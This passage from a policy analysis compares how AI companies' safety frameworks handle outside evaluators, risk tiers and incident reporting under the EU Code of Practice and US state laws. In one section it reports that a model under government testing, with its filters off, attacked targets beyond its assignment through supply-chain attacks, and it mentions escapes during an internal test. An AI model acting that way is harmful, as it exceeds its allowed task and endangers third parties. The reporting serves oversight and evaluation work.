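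The second exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a wider safety margin.

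The Code also sets out what evaluators receive, with separate rules for tests before release and for research on a model already on the market:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified evaluators for each systemic risk | An "adequate number", chosen by criteria that the company publishes |
| Versions of the model | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
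| Inner workings | Written reasoning, internal calculations and raw outputs, as appropriate | Written reasoning, if available |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No minimum |
| Resources | Enough computing power, staff and engineering support | Free access |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control of it, within confidentiality rules | The company may delay it by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
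| Exceptions | Similarly safe model; no evaluator found | Similarly safe model |

Under these periods, a company that wanted to release a model on 1 March 2027 and had no evaluator yet would have to open a 20-day call by 4 January and hand over the model by 1 February, even if it chose an evaluator as soon as the call closed. The Code gives the 20 days of testing as an example of an appropriate period, so a company could argue for less.

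After releasing a model, a company may not retaliate against evaluators for testing it or publishing what they find. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, use their findings as threats or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. The company also may not train its models on the evaluators' test material without permission. Company frameworks offered little precedent for this protection in 2025.

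The AI Office can follow all this through the Model Report, of which the public gets at most a summary. In it, the company explains its choice of evaluators or justifies having none, attaches any available reports from evaluators, and describes whether and how the outside tests influenced its decision.

### What the state laws ask for

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties, but it does not require the developer to hire any. A company that used no outsiders could probably comply by saying so. The public report on each new model must also disclose whether third parties took part in testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, which describes the bill shortly before it became law.

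From January 2027, New York's final act will require developers to describe any outside testing "in detail", a fuller account than California's law requires. The act no longer includes third-party audits, so developers will still be free to do no outside testing.

Both states can enforce a framework, so a developer that promised 20 days of outside testing for every model could face a penalty for allowing only 15, while one that made no such promise could skip the testing.

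### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's compliance framework has a three-sentence section called "Input from external experts", and each sentence uses "may". The company may ask outsiders to help assess risks or judge safeguards, this may include independent evaluators, and OpenAI may also rely on commissioned reports and public research. Under the Code, reading public research is a separate step that cannot replace testing the model.

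OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". This wording most closely matches an earlier version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, and does not come from the Code's rule on evaluators. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source, but Anthropic committed to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains", while OpenAI's version makes this optional. OpenAI could have followed the Code's wording more closely by using METR's example framework, which has a heading "Independent external evaluators", the Code's own term.

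Other passages in OpenAI's framework are somewhat firmer. When the company judges whether a model has reached a risk tier, it considers further evidence "such as" expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". Its written justification for accepting a risk draws on outside experts' recommendations "as available and appropriate". These passages describe outside testing as part of OpenAI's normal process but don't commit the company to it for any particular model. The framework also sets no minimum time or level of access and does not mention a right to publish. OpenAI may cover these points in the fuller text it gives the AI Office.

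Google's commitment is no stronger, since Google involves outside experts "as needed" and decides when they are needed. Both companies signed the Code's safety chapter, so they are still bound by its rule despite this wording. Nothing in their published frameworks indicates that the rule exists.

### Anthropic's review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's voluntary policy has far more detailed rules on outside experts, but they mainly concern its Risk Reports. A reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report and writes a public commentary on its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the public version. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

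In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic commits itself to a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Both conditions are narrow:

- Highly capable: the model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set this at a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automated research.
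- Significantly redacted: someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold. In February 2026, the company wrote that an earlier, lower threshold for automated research was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The main trigger for outside review therefore depends on the kind of internal judgement that an outsider would be most useful in checking.

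The redaction condition makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes nearly in full. But unlike casual readers, an appointed reviewer has agreed to spend the time and gets answers to follow-up questions. A summary table in version 3.1 also lists review by at least one outside party among Anthropic's plans for highly capable models, without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, the table adds nothing to the rest of the policy, so the redaction condition still seems to apply.

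Version 3.2, in effect since 29 April 2026, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if neither condition holds. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, whereas under version 3.1 Anthropic only had to consult it. The review may be private, so the public might never see the result.

Anthropic is more specific than the Code about conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic adds that review teams should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

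Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports comes much later than the Code's tests. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. A reviewer who found a serious flaw might therefore publish it weeks after customers had started using the model. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board's review, and that it may require this later.

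The policy also provides for something closer to an audit, in which a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The check does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were sound.

Anthropic made all these promises in its voluntary policy, which is separate from the compliance framework it put forward under SB 53. The law requires that framework to have its own passage on third parties, but leaves the amount of outside assessment entirely to the developer. When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

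In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic included "engaging external evaluators" among the obligations that governments should place on frontier developers. This requirement would go further than both SB 53 and the review of Risk Reports that Anthropic voluntarily promises.

### Who has tested recent models

Outside testing has been more common than the companies' promises suggest. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three organisations that have tested the company's models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR. The first two are government bodies and have no commercial reason to please a developer.

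METR had access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the expertise to test it, but ran out of sufficiently difficult tests. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of the model at 16 hours or more and warns that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

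OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute tested the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulation runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, using a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

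This is close to what the Code calls for, since an outside body tested a version with fewer safeguards and published an unflattering result. OpenAI therefore did better than its written commitment, which would have allowed it to release Astra without asking anyone. AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI may have had them earlier, and it should explain in its Model Report whether they affected the decision to release.

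The example also shows why access matters. Testing with the filters off let AISI see what the model would do if someone got past them or stole the model. Otherwise, AISI would have learned mainly how well the filters blocked requests.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

The biggest changes of autumn 2026 came from outside the Code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing three steps to control the speed of AI development. The first was to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

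Anthropic says it is giving a team from METR "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. The team could learn things that tests of a finished model would miss, such as how staff use models internally and which warnings they ignore. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test, so an embedded team might have noticed the earlier escapes, which the Code's pre-release tests would not necessarily have revealed.

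An embedded team may also come to depend operationally on the company, since it works on the company's systems with the company's permission. The Code's definition of independence covers this kind of dependence, and the Code mentions contracts and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to protect an evaluator's freedom. For an embedded team, the important terms would be whether it can publish without approval and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

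On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). For Google, an external auditor is a more definite commitment than its promise to use experts "as needed". But an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as described without testing what its models can do, so the accord would not satisfy the Code's rule on evaluators.

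Illinois goes further than California by legally requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's registry makes qualified auditors easier to find, but companies have no duty to hire one. The Illinois requirement will give auditors paying clients, which bears on the companies' main argument against promising more.

### Whether qualified reviewers are scarce

Anthropic says its commitment is narrow because there is a lack of suitable reviewers. It wrote in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice" and that it regards external review as an experiment. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create such organisations, and that committing to work with them would be a "credible demand signal". They write that until then the company will be "grading its own homework".

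Anthropic has a point that few organisations can review a whole Risk Report. A reviewer must understand weapons, security, model behaviour and how tests can mislead, and must be trusted with commercial secrets. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by letting Anthropic divide a report among several specialists.

The argument is weaker for testing models, since Anthropic names three organisations that have done it. The amount of work is also manageable. Suppose six developers each released three flagship models a year, and each model needed outside tests for the Code's four specified risks. That makes 72 evaluations. If each took 20 business days, a team working continuously could finish about 12 a year, so six teams could do them all. More teams may be needed in practice, because tests may take longer, releases bunch together, and an expert on pathogens cannot fill in for an expert on cyberattacks.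 But even three times as many teams would cost little compared with what these companies spend on development.

The Code handles a shortage of outside evaluators better than the companies' frameworks do. A signatory that cannot find an evaluator must show that it looked, and must count the missing tests against the model when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, which "may" use outside evaluators, and Google, which uses them "as needed", set no consequence for going without them. A company could adopt the Code's approach in its public framework without promising to hire evaluators it cannot find.

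Demand from the companies would not make evaluators independent, because those who live on fees from AI developers depend on the firms they judge. Anthropic's criteria would exclude a reviewer whose revenue came entirely from such firms. Public institutes avoid this problem, but governments decide their budgets and priorities. From 2028, Illinois will provide the first test of whether demand brings auditors into the market. If they set up business once the law guarantees them clients, a firm commitment from the companies could probably have had a similar effect earlier.

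## Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Meta

Microsoft, xAI and Meta have all rewritten their safety frameworks since the EU published its Code. Amazon's latest known version dates from February 2025, and Mistral AI had published no framework by December 2025. Here is how the five compare on some of the Code's main demands:

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Mistral AI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
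| Latest known framework | February 2026 | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Laws named | AI Act, the Code, SB 53, RAISE Act | None known | – | AI Act and the Code; SB 53 in the previous version | None |
| Uses "systemic risk" | No | Uses "severe risks" | – | Yes | No, uses "catastrophic risk" |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed, without levels | Not covered | – | Listed, without published tiers | Not covered |
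| Tiers and a decision to accept the risk | Levels for three of five risks; release only at low or medium risk | Thresholds for release | – | Firm decision rule, but no published tiers | Three levels, with conditions for development and release |
| Incident procedure tied to legal reporting | Partly: reports to regulators "as appropriate" | Text predates the duties | – | Yes, within legal deadlines | Partly: reports "as appropriate" |
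| Firm commitment to outside evaluators | No | Text predates the Code | – | No | No |

### Microsoft's single document

Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* a year after publishing the first version. (OpenAI later gave its own compliance framework the same title.) Microsoft's change log is unusually direct about the reason, describing the revision as a "one year update" following the completion of the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Microsoft uses the one document for all three. The changes include two new risk categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google made comparable changes without mentioning a law.

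The log does not link each change to a law, but some have clear likely sources. Manipulation probably comes from the Code, because the state laws leave it out. Microsoft's definition, a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", is also close to the Code's description. Microsoft's promise to publish material revisions within 30 days matches SB 53.

Microsoft's rules on scope also draw on European law. The company screens every model that the three laws cover, as well as any model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If another company built the original and Microsoft does not know how much computing power it used, Microsoft sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations. The 10^25 figure is the AI Act's threshold, which is lower than the American one.

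For weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, Microsoft describes what a model can do at low, medium, high and critical risk. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards, and Microsoft then reassesses it to check that the risk has fallen to low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. This is broader than OpenAI's firm promise, which covers only deployment, but the Code may not be the reason, since METR had already found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's 2025 framework.

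Microsoft's two new categories have no levels. Microsoft says it is "researching approaches" to testing for them and to setting acceptance criteria, but the Code requires measurable tiers for both categories. A model could therefore become highly manipulative without triggering the safeguards that Microsoft attaches to a high or critical rating.

Microsoft commits more firmly than OpenAI or Google to using outside evaluators, though it keeps some discretion. It says it engages qualified third parties in ways appropriate to a model's risk, and that experts outside the development team decide when to involve them. The third parties sometimes test the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's own tests. Such a review would not satisfy the Code, which requires outsiders to test the model themselves. In practice, Microsoft has handed models over for outside testing and is working with the UK's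 AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

On incidents, Microsoft refers to "serious or critical incidents", which combines the European and Californian terms. It sets no deadline for reporting them.

### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon wrote its Frontier Model Safety Framework to fulfil the promises it made in Seoul. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon was still using it in January 2026, when Krishna, Memelli and colleagues reported tests of one of the company's most capable reasoning models in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). They trace the framework to the Paris summit and do not mention a newer version. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, Amazon likewise says that it classifies the risks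 of its Nova models by the safety framework's "Critical Capability Thresholds".

No later version of Amazon's framework appears to be public, nor does a separate document for California's SB 53. Amazon signed the whole Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework that covers all four specified risks, including manipulation. It may have written one and kept it private. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. If Amazon has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and has published nothing newer, its existing framework, written before SB 53 existed, has to meet that law's requirements.

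Mistral, a French company, is the best-known AI developer based in the EU, and it also signed the whole Code. It was not on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, and it is unclear whether Mistral has published anything under the Code since then.

The lack of a public framework does not show that Mistral has broken European law, since a signatory may give its full framework only to the AI Office. If Mistral is below the thresholds in SB 53, it could comply with both laws without publishing a framework, but it would still have broken its promise in Seoul to publish one.

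### xAI's two rewrites

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It has rewritten its framework twice since then, first for California and then for Europe.

| | 20 August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Same as December |
| Law named | None | SB 53 | The AI Act and the Code |
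| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Same | The Code's four |
| Scale of harm | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | No figures |
| Limit for weapons | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on biology and chemistry | Same | None published |
| Limit for dishonesty | Less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of lying under pressure | Same | None published |
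| Decision to release | Benefits may outweigh risks | Same | Only if the risks are acceptable |
| Reporting incidents | "May" notify law enforcement | Same | Reports to authorities within legal deadlines |
| Sharing with outside testers | "May" give them unredacted information | Same | No such passage |

The August version of xAI (2025) used none of the Code's special vocabulary. xAI revised it in December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and declared that the framework complied with that law. Most of the additions cover subjects the law requires. xAI named the outside standards it uses, described how it protects model weights, made particular staff responsible for audits, and promised to review the risk of models evading oversight before using them extensively inside the company. The rest of the text stayed nearly the same.

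The June rewrite was much more thorough. xAI (2026) cites the Code in two footnotes, lists the Code's four risks and follows its steps for analysing them. One section uses a title from the Code, "Systemic risk acceptance determination". By June, xAI had been a signatory for about eleven months, and the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers a month later. The December text also appeared just before a legal deadline, so the prospect of enforcement probably influenced the timing of both.

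xAI's most important new commitment is to develop, release or use a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. In both 2025 versions, xAI wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. On this point xAI now follows the Code more closely than OpenAI or Google does.

xAI also adopts the Code's "Security Goal", which OpenAI left out, and includes insiders and hackers working for states among the attackers its security must stop. In 2025 xAI claimed only that its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state.

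But xAI removed the figures that had made its earlier framework unusual. The June text refers to "risk tiers" without listing any. Outsiders could not check the old weapons limit, because xAI measured it with an internal set of questions, and the old limit on dishonesty allowed a model to lie in almost half the test cases. However, xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, a public test, so independent researchers could have run it on xAI's model, Grok, to check whether the company was keeping its promise. The new text has no comparable limit that they could check.

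xAI's June text has separate passages on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none on manipulation. It no longer includes a promise to protect employees who report breaches of the framework, or a section on public transparency and third-party review. It still mentions red-teaming by human experts, but does not require them to come from outside the company.

xAI's change to its cyberattack safeguards has more to do with the models' capabilities than with the law. In 2025 xAI relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it described special training, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse.

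xAI may have taken some of its wording from competitors. Like OpenAI, whose compliance framework came out a month earlier, it promises incident reports "within the required deadlines" and mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". Like Google, it looks for "significant or severe" risks. A phrase from the Code in one company's framework may therefore have arrived there through another company's.

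It is also unclear which text now serves as xAI's framework under SB 53. The June version has the same title as the December one, which suggests it is a replacement, but xAI does not mention SB 53 or say what happened to the older text. If the June version did replace it, xAI no longer has a separate passage on internal use, which SB 53 requires. The June version also has no change log, although both SB 53 and the Code require companies to explain material changes.

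### Meta's new framework

Meta refused to sign the Code but remains bound by the AI Act, and by SB 53 once it trains a large enough model.

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) is dated 3 February 2025. Meta's change log shows no revision between then and 7 April 2026, when the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced version 1.1. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026), published a day later, announced the new framework and its application to Muse Spark, Meta's first Muse model.

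Meta names no law in the framework and has no known separate document for SB 53, but the text follows American law in several places. The framework covers any model that Meta trained with at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or that may be especially capable in one of the risk areas. Meta also plans to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, as SB 53 requires. In a passage on drones and other machines, Meta refers to actions with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

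The new framework changed both what triggers Meta's safeguards and what happens afterwards:

- Trigger: in 2025 the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It is now enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to one.
- Response at high risk: "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".
- Response at critical risk: "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations".

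Suppose a model gave attackers substantial help with a biological weapon, but a hired expert could have given them the same help. The model might not have met the old standard, because it would not have been essential to the attack. It would meet the new one, so Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before releasing the model.

The softer responses give up a clear promise to stop, but they are not necessarily weaker than the Code, which also lets a company continue once safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Meta's security provision is more doubtful. For models at critical risk, the company promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost can limit protection for the most dangerous models.

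Meta publishes more test thresholds than OpenAI, Google or xAI. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75 percent in every category stays at moderate risk or lower. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on about 13 percent of single attempts has a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Meta provisionally rates a model high risk if it reaches 75 percent in any category, and will not deploy it as planned until harder tests are complete, such as breaking into a network of several defended machines.

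Some of the other figures are lenient. Meta's example criteria for biological weapons require safe responses to at least 80 percent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but only 40 percent when someone is trying to get round the safeguards. Meta says it may raise the figure for riskier models. Even so, outsiders can examine and criticise published figures, which they cannot do with the unpublished limits of OpenAI and xAI.

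Meta also uses parts of the Code that have no equivalent in SB 53. It will update its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined". The review covers how Meta expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The Code contains the same trigger, two subjects and period. Meta also promises the director in charge of risk enough staff, money and computing power, as the Code's eighth commitment calls for. It uses "serious incidents, and near misses" to look for new risks. Meta could have taken this language from the Code, from Google, or from the example in METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

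Meta's framework also leaves out other parts of the Code. It does not use the term "systemic risk" and has no category for manipulation. It involves outside experts only "where appropriate". It gives the Chief AI Officer responsibility for the whole evaluation process and for approving releases, whereas the Code prefers a separate executive to check the work.

The first public results are in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which concludes that safeguards reduce catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant. Meta presented the report in its 8 April announcement, but the report is dated 28 April, so it is either a later edition or came out after the announcement. The report mentions "external evaluations", which could mean tests that outsiders ran or tests that outsiders designed and Meta ran itself.

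### What Meta shows about the effect of signing

If signing the Code caused companies to change their frameworks, the signatories' texts should have changed in ways that Meta's did not. The record is mixed:

| Feature of current frameworks | Signatories | Meta | Likely legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control as a newly added category | Microsoft | Yes | The Code or SB 53 |
| Early review if the framework is "materially undermined" | Google | Yes | The Code |
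| "Systemic risk" as a term | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | No | The AI Act and the Code |
| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI | No | The Code |
| Firm promise of outside tests for each model | None of these five | No | The Code |

Meta moved in the same direction as the signatories on loss of control, reviews, governance and reporting, so signing is not needed to explain those changes. SB 53 accounts for some of them. The Code is a more likely source of the review clause, and Meta had a reason to consult it because the Commission advised non-signatories to compare their measures with the Code. Comparing Meta with the signatories therefore gives some evidence about the effect of signing, but it does not show what companies would have done if the Code had never existed.

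The clearest difference is manipulation, which all five signatories in the table now list and Meta does not. This is weak evidence that signing matters, because signatories have promised to assess manipulation, while Meta is free to argue that its own list of risks is adequate. But Meta also has another reason to omit it, since it includes a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and influence campaigns usually work gradually. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other safety processes. The evidence is weaker still because Amazon signed the Code and its latest known framework does not cover manipulation either.

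The difference may also matter less than it seems. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI list manipulation but publish no level at which they would act, so their frameworks commit them to little more on manipulative models than Meta's does. Meta has published more on measurable thresholds than most signatories.

Meta's example alone is weak evidence. Between its two frameworks, the company also introduced a new family of models and put new officers in charge of risk, and either change could have led it to rewrite the framework. A better test would compare several large developers that did not sign the Code. The obvious candidates, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no frameworks by late 2025, so there was no earlier text to compare later versions with.
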